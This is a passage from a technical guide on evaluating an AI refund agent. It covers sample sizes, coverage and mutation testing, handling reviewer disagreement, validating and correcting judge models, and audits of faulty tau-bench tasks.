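The 300 candidates matched the traffic closely. On each axis, no more than 2.3% of them would have had to change category to match the real requests, compared with between 23% and 79% for SWE-bench. Shi and colleagues then screened the candidates for difficulty, and the final 129 tasks may match less well. The selection also isn't random, so the usual margins of error don't strictly apply.

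### How many cases

For a random sample, the number of cases needed to estimate a pass rate is

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²,

where *p* is the expected pass rate, *e* is the acceptable margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Rudd and colleagues use the example of an expected pass rate of 80% and a margin of five points, which gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 cases. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number to 984.

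The formula gives the number of cases needed to estimate one pass rate. If the shop wanted a five-point margin in each of its four strata, it would need about 60 order queries, 140 refunds, 210 exchanges and 325 complaints, or roughly 730 cases in all. Complaints need the most because their pass rate is closest to 50%, where results vary most.

Running 50 cases five times each reveals more about those 50 situations but little about situations missing from the set. It is not equivalent to having 250 different cases, because an agent that misreads a message once will probably misread the same message again.

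The formula is also unreliable near 100%. If the agent passes all 50 identity cases, setting *p* = 1 gives an uncertainty of zero. A better approach is to find the failure rate *f* at which the agent would have only a 5% chance of passing all 50. Solving (1 − *f*)^50 = 0.05 gives 5.8%, so even after a perfect result, the shop can't rule out that the agent pays about one impostor in 17.

A small set is enough early in development, when changes tend to have large effects. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures is for teams at that stage, so it doesn't conflict with these numbers. In one of Commey's experiments, for example, adding generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reduced its passes on a set of document-based questions from 26 out of 30 to 9, a drop large enough to notice with far fewer than 246 cases.

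Commey recommends a golden set of 50 to 200 cases so that a team can run it on every change, and gives 100 as a practical minimum for an early-stage system. The table shows how precise an estimate from each size would be if the cases were a random sample.

| Cases | Margin of error at an 80% pass rate | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 points | Checking known failures early in development |
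| 50 | ±11.1 points | Checking known failures, noticing large effects |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | Running after every change |
| 246 | ±5.0 points | Estimating the pass rate on real traffic |
| 984 | ±2.5 points | Estimating it more precisely |

A set of 50 to 200 cases, which Commey says should be large enough to detect regressions, is large enough to detect only fairly big ones. In the same report, Commey estimates that reliably detecting a five-point difference takes 400 to 600 cases per version.

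The shop could start with 40 past failures and run them after every edit to the prompt. Once the agent is stable, the shop could add the 200 sampled cases and run the full set before each release.

### Measuring coverage

A large set can still leave part of the agent untested. *AgentAssay* defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that it uses during testing. If the refund agent has eight tools and uses six, its tool coverage is 75%. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that the measure is crude, because one trivial call counts as much as a thorough test.

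*AgentAssay* measures boundary coverage similarly, counting a boundary as tested if the agent calls a tool with a value at or near the minimum or maximum. A $100.00 refund would cover the shop's limit. But a correct agent hands over a $100.01 request without calling the refund tool, so the measure can't show whether the set includes that request. The shop would do better to count the cases directly. Its rulings table has four rules with an example on each side, and each of the eight examples should have a case.

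Policy coverage requires a list of everything the policy says. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building agents, breaks policies into "atomic facts", which are single, independently checkable statements such as the amount of a fee. The shop could split refund policy 3.2 in the same way and note which cases test each statement. A case should count as a test of a statement only if it isolates that statement. A refund request for an engraved mug that cost $120 and arrived 31 days ago involves three rules, so if the agent hands the request over, nobody can tell which rule it followed.

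*AgentAssay* combines its tool and boundary measures with three others into one overall score. A list of untested tools and statements is more useful to the shop than this score, because it shows which cases to write next.

### Testing the set with planted faults

Coverage shows that a case exercised part of the agent, but not that the case would fail if that part broke. The shop can check this by deliberately breaking a copy of the agent and running the set on it, which programmers call mutation testing. *AgentAssay* defines four classes of fault for agents, shown here with examples from the shop.

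| Class | Possible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete, reword or reorder instructions, or add irrelevant text | Delete the rule about personalised goods |
| Tool | Remove a tool, reorder the list or make a description misleading | Remove the identity check |
| Model | Use a similar model or an older one | Go back to last year's model |
| Context | Shorten, reorder or add irrelevant material to what the agent reads | Cut off half of the order history |

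An agent's results vary between runs even without a fault, so one new failure doesn't prove that the set has caught the fault. *AgentAssay* counts a fault as caught if the verdict on a scenario changes or its pass rate changes significantly. It also counts a shift in the agent's outputs or steps when the pass rate stays the same. That kind of shift would show up in the behavioural baseline rather than the golden set, because no golden set case has failed. The final score is the number of faults caught divided by the number planted, leaving out any that don't affect behaviour.

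*AgentAssay* does not yet report how many planted faults its tests catch, and describes those experiments as in preparation. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) compared three ways of choosing tests. They planted 1,084 faults in ten workflows where several agents pass work to one another, and ran each test three times. The smoke suite covers the agents closest to the start of the workflow and their tools, the random suite contains 10% of all possible tests, and the task-success suite tests each agent and one of its tools. The table shows the percentage of faults each suite caught.

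| Planted fault | Smoke tests | Random 10% | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's instructions cleared | 38% | 27% | 32% |
| A tool returns errors or malformed results | 73% | 11% | 26% |
| A tool taken away from an agent | 100% | 71% | 86% |
| A forbidden tool made available | 62% | 49% | 57% |
| A restriction deleted, tool still unusable | 28% | 19% | 20% |

A fourth suite, which tested every agent, tool, handover and restriction, caught every fault, but this was inevitable because Kahani and Bagherzadeh had excluded any fault it could not detect.

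The other rates may also be too high. A fault counted as caught if the agent's steps changed in at least two of three runs, even if the result was still acceptable, and some of those changes could have happened by chance. All the tests used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the exact percentages may not apply to other agents.

The smoke tests did much better than the random suite because a suite can catch a broken tool only if one of its cases makes the agent use that tool. Faults involving forbidden tools are harder to catch because an agent rarely uses one unless somebody asks. The three suites caught between 40% and 56% of the faults that could lead to a forbidden call. The refund agent's suite therefore needs cases in which customers ask for things the agent must not do, such as a refund to a different card.

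The shop might plant 12 faults, three from each class, and run the set three times on each faulty copy. With 200 cases, that makes 7,200 trials. It can save money by running only the cases related to each fault, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh did, but it would then miss side effects on other cases. The shop should run these trials in a test environment so that a broken refund tool can't issue real refunds.

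If the set catches nine of the 12, the three it missed deserve more attention than the 75% score. Some may be harmless. For example, if the shop deletes the $100 limit from the prompt but the refund tool still enforces it, no customer can receive too much. Others will show that the set is missing a case. Chawla and Koul planted 192 small faults in their repaired tools, and their tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 could not have affected the result on the recorded inputs, because each recording tests only one situation. The shop's set will have the same problem if its only personalised item is a $120 engraved mug. The agent will hand the refund request over because the mug costs more than $100, even after somebody has deleted the rule about engraving.

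## Labelling cases when experts disagree

REF-014 has one correct outcome because the head of customer service has ruled that day 30 counts. In many other cases, two people who know the policy well will reach different verdicts on the same transcript. A team that settles these disagreements by vote, or deletes the disputed cases, gets tidy labels that may be wrong. The right response depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

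### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example from the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A reviewer misreads a delivery date and passes a refund on day 31 | Label the case again |
| Missing information | One reviewer saw in the database that the refund had failed; the other read only the messages | Give both reviewers the same records, then label again |
| Ambiguous rule | The courier left the parcel with a neighbour, who kept it for a week, and the policy doesn't say which day is day 0 | Refer the question to the policy owner |
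| Difference of values or expertise | One reviewer finds three apologies warm and the other finds them excessive | Record both verdicts as acceptable |

All four appear in a spreadsheet as one pass and one fail. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model to make a similar separation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish between real differences in how people interpret a task, lapses of attention, and the effect of making people pick one answer when they consider several reasonable.

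Using the wrong remedy makes the golden set less reliable. If the shop records an answer based on a misread date as a second acceptable answer, the agent can repeat that mistake and still pass. Making two people relabel the apologies until they agree is also a mistake, because the final labels then reflect only which of them gave in first.

When experts have different specialties, they often disagree because one knows a fact that the other doesn't. Suppose a payments specialist fails a transcript because the agent refunded an expired card and the money will bounce, but the support lead, who didn't know this, passed it. The support lead should read the specialist's note and label the case again. Accepting two verdicts makes sense only if the experts still disagree once they know the same facts.

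### A labelling procedure

Two people who know the policy each label every transcript without seeing the other's verdict or the judge model's. Each person marks the transcript pass or fail, ticks a box if the opposite verdict would also be reasonable, and writes a sentence explaining the verdict and citing the policy clause.

Reviewers' reasons are useful even when their verdicts match. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language model answers sometimes all gave the same score but explained it differently. Two of the shop's reviewers might both fail a transcript, one because the agent skipped the identity check and the other because it sounded curt. If the next version of the agent checks identity but is just as curt, they will disagree.

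The team measures agreement before anyone discusses the cases, because after a discussion the labels are no longer independent. Then an adjudicator, who should not be one of the two reviewers, reads both sets of reasons and identifies the cause of each disagreement before choosing the label. The adjudicator should also read a sample of the cases the reviewers agreed on, since two people trained by the same manager can share a misunderstanding.

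Suppose the reviewers disagree on 15 transcripts out of 100. The adjudicator finds five slips, three cases of missing information, four disputes about parcels left with neighbours and three about tone. One ruling from the head of customer service can settle all four disputes about parcels. The team adds that ruling to the guidelines and searches for other cases it affects, including ones the reviewers had agreed on.

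The team needs fresh transcripts to find out whether the new guidelines work. Measuring agreement again on the same 15 would mostly test whether the reviewers remember the answers.

The team keeps every original label, along with the reviewer, the date, the reason and the version of the guidelines, and stores the adjudicated label beside them. Overwriting the originals would erase the record that 15 of the 100 cases were in dispute.

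Labelling everything twice is expensive, and labelling a subset twice may be enough to check the guidelines. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, had one expert label 320 model responses and a second expert label 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge model's. The shop could do the same for routine transcripts, but should label every item in its golden set twice.

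### Measuring agreement

The table shows the two reviewers' verdicts on the 100 transcripts.

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 80 | 8 |
| First reviewer fails | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 transcripts, or 85%. That sounds good, but two people who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they never read a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two reviewers, allows for this:

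kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The first reviewer passes 88% of the transcripts and the second passes 87%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% and both fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, so they would agree on 78.1% by chance. They actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

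Kappa is so low because the two reviewers rarely agree about failures. Of the 20 transcripts that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only five. If the agent had been worse, and the reviewers had agreed on 45 passes and 40 failures with the same 15 disputes, agreement would still have been 85% but kappa would have been 0.70.

This also makes kappa hard to compare between tasks. Alnasser and colleagues' two experts agreed on 82% of labels for one question and 70% for another, yet the kappas were 0.56 and 0.52. Chance agreement, calculated from those figures, was about 59% for the first question and 38% for the second. The shop should publish the table of verdicts along with kappa so readers can see where the experts disagreed.

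Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. For the shop's 100 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0 to 0.63, so a rise from 0.31 to 0.40 after a change to the guidelines could easily be chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of reviewers and tolerates missing labels, which is convenient when five support staff each label part of the set. It can also count a dispute between scores of 1 and 4 as worse than one between 1 and 2. The definition is

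alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For pass or fail verdicts, the expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the labels differ. The shop has 175 pass labels and 25 fail labels, so this is 2 × 175 × 25 / (200 × 199), or 0.220. The observed disagreement is 0.15, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.220, or about 0.32. With two reviewers and no missing labels, alpha and kappa are usually this close.

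Neither statistic shows why experts disagree. Sometimes the categories are too fine. Alnasser and colleagues' experts had to decide whether a model faced with an objection had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, and their kappa was 0.54. Merging the four categories into two raised it to 0.67. If the shop's reviewers can't reliably tell a "good" explanation from an "excellent" one, the shop can merge the two labels.

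### What happens if the team discards disputed cases

Some teams keep only the cases on which all experts agree. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal Amazon golden set of 500 conversations. Two experts rated each conversation from 1 to 4 for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance, and the set included only those where they agreed on all three ratings. Shah and colleagues present this as a guarantee of quality. The filter removes many labelling errors, but it also removes borderline conversations, where an agent or a judge model is most likely to go wrong.

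If the shop throws out the refund agent's 15 disputed transcripts, 80 of the remaining 85 are passes, a pass rate of 94%. Suppose instead that the adjudicator passes five of the 15, fails seven and marks three as acceptable either way. Then 85 of the 100 transcripts are passes and 12 are failures, including seven that the shop would have missed by discarding the disputes. The pass rate is between 85% and 88%, depending on how the shop counts the other three.

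Removing disputed cases also makes a judge model look more accurate than it is. If the only failures left in the set are five clear ones, the team can't measure how often the judge misses subtle ones. The team should remove a case only if nobody can repair it, for example because the transcript lacks the tool results needed to settle the disagreement, and should report how many cases it removed and why.

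### One authority or a spread of opinions

For some teams, it is simplest to let one person decide every case. The head of customer service is already responsible for the policy, and one person usually labels more quickly and consistently than a committee. A vote among reviewers can't replace that person's decision. If seven out of ten support staff think the window starts when the customer collects the parcel from the neighbour, the policy is unclear, and someone still has to decide when the window starts.

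If one person labels every case, their mistakes go unnoticed. Any unusual preferences they have about, say, how an agent should apologise become part of the golden set. The team also can't measure agreement, because it has no second set of labels to compare.

The opposite approach is to keep the distribution of verdicts, recording that six out of ten reviewers passed a reply instead of labelling it a pass. This preserves the difference between a reply that everyone liked and one that divided opinion. Someone still has to choose a cutoff before the team can calculate a pass rate, and Guerdan and colleagues call that choice a policy decision. A distribution also requires several reviewers per case, and it reflects their careless mistakes as well as their opinions.

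The shop can use both approaches for different criteria. Identity, money and deadlines have a policy owner and need one answer, so two reviewers label them and the owner settles any disagreements. Tone and clarity depend on how customers react, so it makes more sense to collect several opinions on those. But a trial should always fail if the agent breaks a hard rule, such as by paying before it verifies the customer, even if nine out of ten reviewers didn't mind.

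### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers also change their minds as they work, which makes all of this harder. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for language model output. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and arrive at a set of checks that matched their grades.

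Shankar and colleagues use "criteria drift" to describe how participants in their study needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria only by grading. Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For instance, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

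Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. The study was too short to test this, and its nine participants, experienced developers doing an unfamiliar task, were not much like support staff who have applied a refund policy for years. Reviewers also have much more room to reinterpret a criterion like "a clear explanation" than a $100 limit.

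In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and ordinary users wrote criteria, and both groups also revised them after seeing outputs. The paper raises the question of whether people are discovering what they want or fitting their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. The two practitioners who relaxed the proper noun rule could have been doing either. If the refund agent often forgets to state the amount, reviewers may gradually stop minding, and the golden set will come to describe what the agent does instead of what the policy requires. The shop can let reviewers clarify a criterion, but should send any proposal to relax one to the policy owner.

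*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a later scoring tool, argues that to produce good criteria, people have to compare groups of outputs as well as look at individual ones, so they can see which features separate good from bad. For example, the shop's reviewers may notice that several bad handovers lack an apology and add a rule about apologies, without checking how many good handovers lack one too.

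The most extensive evidence of changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters pick the better answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. It rose even when the same voter judged the same pair again. Voters became harder to please, but their preferences stayed the same in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

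Voters wrote their own prompts, so harder prompts could explain some of the rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for language, subject and difficulty, and the rise remained, although their data had only labels for the prompts, not the text. The shop's reviewers work from a written policy and will probably drift less. Still, if they graded the old agent in March and the new one in June, a stricter standard could make an improvement look like a regression. Grading both versions' outputs in the same session, shuffled and with the version hidden, avoids this.

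Relabelling old transcripts can reveal drift in reviewers' standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's change in standards from other unchanged models and subtracted it, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a control idea in two waves of human ratings to separate real improvement in a system that generates research ideas from a shift in the raters' standards. The shop could slip the same 30 old transcripts into every labelling round. If reviewers passed 27 of them in March and 20 in June, the agent can't have caused the drop, because the transcripts were the same.

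When a criterion does change, earlier grades may no longer be valid. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants wanted everyone to look at 20 examples or more before choosing criteria. The shop can grade a pilot batch of that size, write the guidelines, discard the pilot grades and start again. (Deliberate changes to the refund policy are a separate matter.)

### Validating a judge model without one right label

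A judge model makes it affordable to grade thousands of transcripts, but the team first has to compare its verdicts with people's. The usual method is to ask several people for one verdict each, take the majority as the right answer and choose the judge that matches it most often. This method is unreliable when more than one verdict is reasonable.

Suppose 60 of 100 replies have an obvious verdict on tone and the other 40 could reasonably pass or fail. People who have to choose tend to pass those 40. Judge A gets all 60 obvious replies right but fails the other 40, so it matches the people 60% of the time. Judge B gets 45 of the obvious replies right and passes the other 40, so it matches them 85% of the time. The usual method picks judge B, although it made 15 real mistakes and judge A made none.

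Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each reviewer for a "response set" instead, which is every verdict the reviewer considers reasonable. The tick box in the shop's procedure does this. With response sets, judge A scores 100% and judge B 85%, so their ranking reverses.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. It compared the performance of judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method with that of judges chosen using response sets. The judge chosen by forced choice performed up to 31% worse, though the typical gap was smaller. The two methods have less room to differ on a task with few ambiguous cases, so the shop would expect a small gap on refund amounts and a bigger one on tone.

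It is risky to accept a judge just because it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Alnasser and colleagues found a kappa of 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts, on whether a model had maintained or changed its claim. They took this as a sign that the distinction was hard for everybody. But where both experts agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it was making mistakes that they weren't. With the four categories merged into two, it matched them 85.2% of the time.

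Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judge models gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same text more than once, so the shop should run its judge several times on some of the transcripts. *RubricCraft* (2026) identifies what the judge is shown as another source of error. A judge that reads only the messages can't check whether "your refund is on its way" is true.

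A team also has to validate the judge again after it changes the guidelines. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations but left the responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but Gemma and LLaMA, two families of open models, did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have written some of them badly, but that is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. If the shop relaxes its rule on apologies, it can't assume that the judge will apply the new rule.

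Changing the judge often affects rankings less than individual verdicts. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on harmful social behaviour, and replacing the judge model barely changed their order. A judge that is too strict with every agent can still rank them correctly. But the shop also wants to know how often its agent fails, and for that it has to correct the judge's errors.

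### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good trials that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad trials that it fails. The pass rate it reports mixes correct passes with bad trials that slipped through:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

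corrected = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the shop's judge passes 85% of trials and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected pass rate is (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.75, or 86.7%.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. This judge's reported rate matches the true rate at 80%. If the true pass rate for complaints is 70%, the judge will report 72.5%. The judge also shrinks differences, so a true improvement of four points will look like three.

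The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of trials that both the experts and the judge have graded. Say experts grade 300 randomly chosen trials and pass 260. The judge passes 247 of those 260 (95%) and fails 32 of the other 40 (80%). The judge then grades another 2,000 trials alone. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate *c* as

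[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *c*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *c*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed pass rate on *n* trials, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of trials that the experts passed and failed. The square root is 2.2 points, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4.3 points.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the 300 expert labels. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of trials, the margin would fall only to 3.8 points, which is roughly what the shop would get from the expert labels alone.

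Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. On the calibration set, the judge's pass rate is 85% and the experts' is 86.7%, so the result is 0.85 − (0.85 − 0.867), which is again 86.7%. A tuned version called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

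estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's verdicts, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The value that minimises the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the experts', and is about 0.59 here.

| Method | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 trials | 85.0% | ±1.6 points |
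| Experts alone, 300 trials | 86.7% | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 86.7% | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86.7% | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 86.7% | ±2.9 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin, but that margin ignores the judge's errors, and the resulting range just misses 86.7%. The order of the last three rows agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

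These margins assume 2,300 separate conversations, and would be wider if the shop had run 460 cases five times each. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar problem because it makes many comparisons from each of 82 scientific papers. It repeatedly resamples whole papers and recalculates the result, and the shop can do the same with whole cases.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can stay accurate when the agent changes. Suppose a new version has a true pass rate of 70%, so the judge reports 72.5%. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the correction recovers the true 70%. Prediction-powered inference with the old calibration set would add 1.7 points and give 74.2%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a team can reuse Rogan–Gladen calibration for another model if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI++ needs expert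 labels for the model under test.

But the error rates may change. If the new version's mistakes are harder to spot and specificity falls to 0.60, the judge's pass rate will be 78.5%, and correcting it with the old figures will give 78% for an agent whose true pass rate is 70%. The shop should therefore have experts label some trials from each major version, and check complaints separately from order queries.

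No correction formula can make up for a judge that misses most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model that monitored agents handling real transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.20, the denominator of the correction would be 0.15, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate would become an error of nearly seven points in the corrected rate. If such a judge reports no failures, the shop has learned almost nothing about how many there are, and its experts will have to read the transcripts.

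All these corrections also treat the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. If the shop skipped adjudication and used one hurried reviewer's verdicts, its estimate would be just as precise, but it would measure how often that reviewer would pass the agent.

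## Finding mistakes in cases and graders

Two careful reviewers can agree on a wrong label, and a correct label doesn't help if the grader is wrong about what the agent did. Sierra, the company that built τ-bench, for example, wrote the benchmark's customer scenarios by hand and checked each task before adding it. Later audits still found faults in about half of the 50 airline tasks.

### Faults in τ-bench's airline tasks

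In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working at Amazon, checked every airline and retail task in τ-bench. They estimated that mistakes in the tasks capped airline scores at roughly 70% and retail scores at about 92%. On their corrected version, τ-bench Verified, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 51.3% to 72.1%. Corrected answers may not explain all of that rise, because the team also added detail to the simulated users' instructions, which it had found too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks.

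Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists known issues in 24 of the 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The best score is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26. The leaderboard links to *SABER*, and the Amazon team also flagged 24 tasks, so this is probably the same finding.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for the Amazon audit, having found faults in 25 tasks before they learned of it. Twenty tasks are on both lists and nine are on only one (kappa = 0.64), so even people looking for faults disagree about what counts as one.

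When Kirgis and colleagues left out their 25 faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would pass a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those figures imply that agents passed a faulty task five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. Some of the rise comes from how the team searched for faults, because it started with tasks that almost no agent passed, although it then checked each suspected task by hand.

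Sierra has since revised the benchmark. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) compared the task files before and after the τ³-bench release and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed.

Kirgis and colleagues list 25 faulty tasks: nine with answers that contradict the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions and eight with database or grading errors. The table divides the faults into narrower categories, with examples from their list and from Cuadron and colleagues' corrections.

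| Mistake | Example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer breaks the policy | The agent must exchange an item for an identical one, but the policy requires a different option | Expected answer |
| The instructions allow several answers | The customer pays with "the credit card" but has two, and only one counts as correct | Simulated user's instructions |
| The expected answer is too narrow | The customer could have no checked bags or three free ones, but only one total passes | Expected answer |
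| The records conflict | A flight has one date in the reservation and another in the flight database | Database |
| A tool is broken | Upgrading the cabin changes the price and nothing else | Tool |
| The grader misreads a correct action | A mismatch in data types makes a correct cancellation fail | Grader |

### Policy loopholes

Sometimes none of these repairs is enough, because the policy doesn't settle what the agent should do. Cao calls this gap a policy loophole.

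Cao first looked for loopholes in the policies alone, reading them clause by clause with some help from a language model. Cao asked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. This reading found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. Cao then examined tasks on which GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking or Mistral-Large-3 had failed at least one of four trials. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear, and a competent person could have defended the same decision. Seven airline tasks and no retail tasks met these conditions.

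The retail policy has loopholes too, but its tools close them. For example, the policy lets an agent call the exchange tool only once per order but doesn't specify whether a failed call counts. The tool enforces one interpretation, so no agent can act on the other. Cao suggests that ambiguity spoils an evaluation only where the tools leave the decision to the agent. This is plausible, though two policies are too few to test it.

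The three models passed 37% of trials on the seven tasks and 51% on the rest. Nearly all of that gap comes from two tasks about delayed flights, although Cao concludes that loopholes depress scores. The models passed one of their 24 trials on these two tasks and 30 of 60 (50%) on the other five, which is almost the same rate as on ordinary tasks. The policy allows a compensation certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but the expected answer in the delayed-flight tasks gave one to customers who had changed nothing. Cuadron and colleagues treat this simply as a mistake in the expected answer, which seems a more natural reading than Cao's.

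Cao's evidence that loopholes make agents inconsistent holds up better. The variance of four pass-or-fail trials is 0 if they all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. Without the two certificate tasks, the average variance is 0.14 on loophole tasks and 0.07 on ordinary ones.

Sierra's revision changed all seven tasks but left both policies unchanged. Under the airline policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but any customer may change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade out of basic economy and then change the flight. In one revised task, the customer asks to do this, and the agent should do it. In another, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should refuse to change the flight.

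Cao calls these opposite answers under the same clause, which is a little strong because the two customers want different things and a single rule could produce both answers. Cao proposes such a rule, under which the agent should not suggest an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer explicitly asks for it. But the policy still doesn't include it, so the next person to write a task about a customer who would happily upgrade has to guess the right answer.

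Cao therefore argues for amending the policy. One new sentence settles every present and future task that depends on the clause, whereas repairs to individual tasks must be repeated and can contradict each other. Maintainers of a public benchmark have a reason to hesitate, because the policy is part of the agent's prompt and a new sentence could affect behaviour on all 50 tasks, making old scores harder to compare. That reason is weaker once 29 tasks have changed anyway.

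It is weaker still for a business, because real customers will find the same gaps. Suppose a customer of the shop wants to return two $60 kettles. The agent says that $120 is over the limit, and the customer replies, "Then refund one today and I'll ask about the other tomorrow." The policy applies the limit to the whole request but doesn't cover whether a customer may split it. The team could give the case one right answer by making the simulated customer refuse to split the request, but the live agent would still have no rule to follow. The head of customer service therefore needs to decide whether customers may split requests.

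### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a trial that the benchmark records as a failure even though the agent did the task correctly or the task was impossible. A false pass is a trial that the benchmark records as a pass even though the agent did something wrong.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured false failures among agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They took 150 trials that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every trial from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the trials without seeing the models' verdicts, including all 74 for which the models had given different verdicts or different reasons for the failure.

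Under the final labels, 23 of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 16 of these cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. One broken task was to find the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

That 15.3% depends a lot on who is judging. On the 104 trials that everyone reviewed, the four judges' estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. It also depends on what evidence the judges see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of successes wrongly marked as failures that each model detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. For a refund agent, the equivalent evidence is the tool results and the final state of the database, which the shop should store with every transcript.

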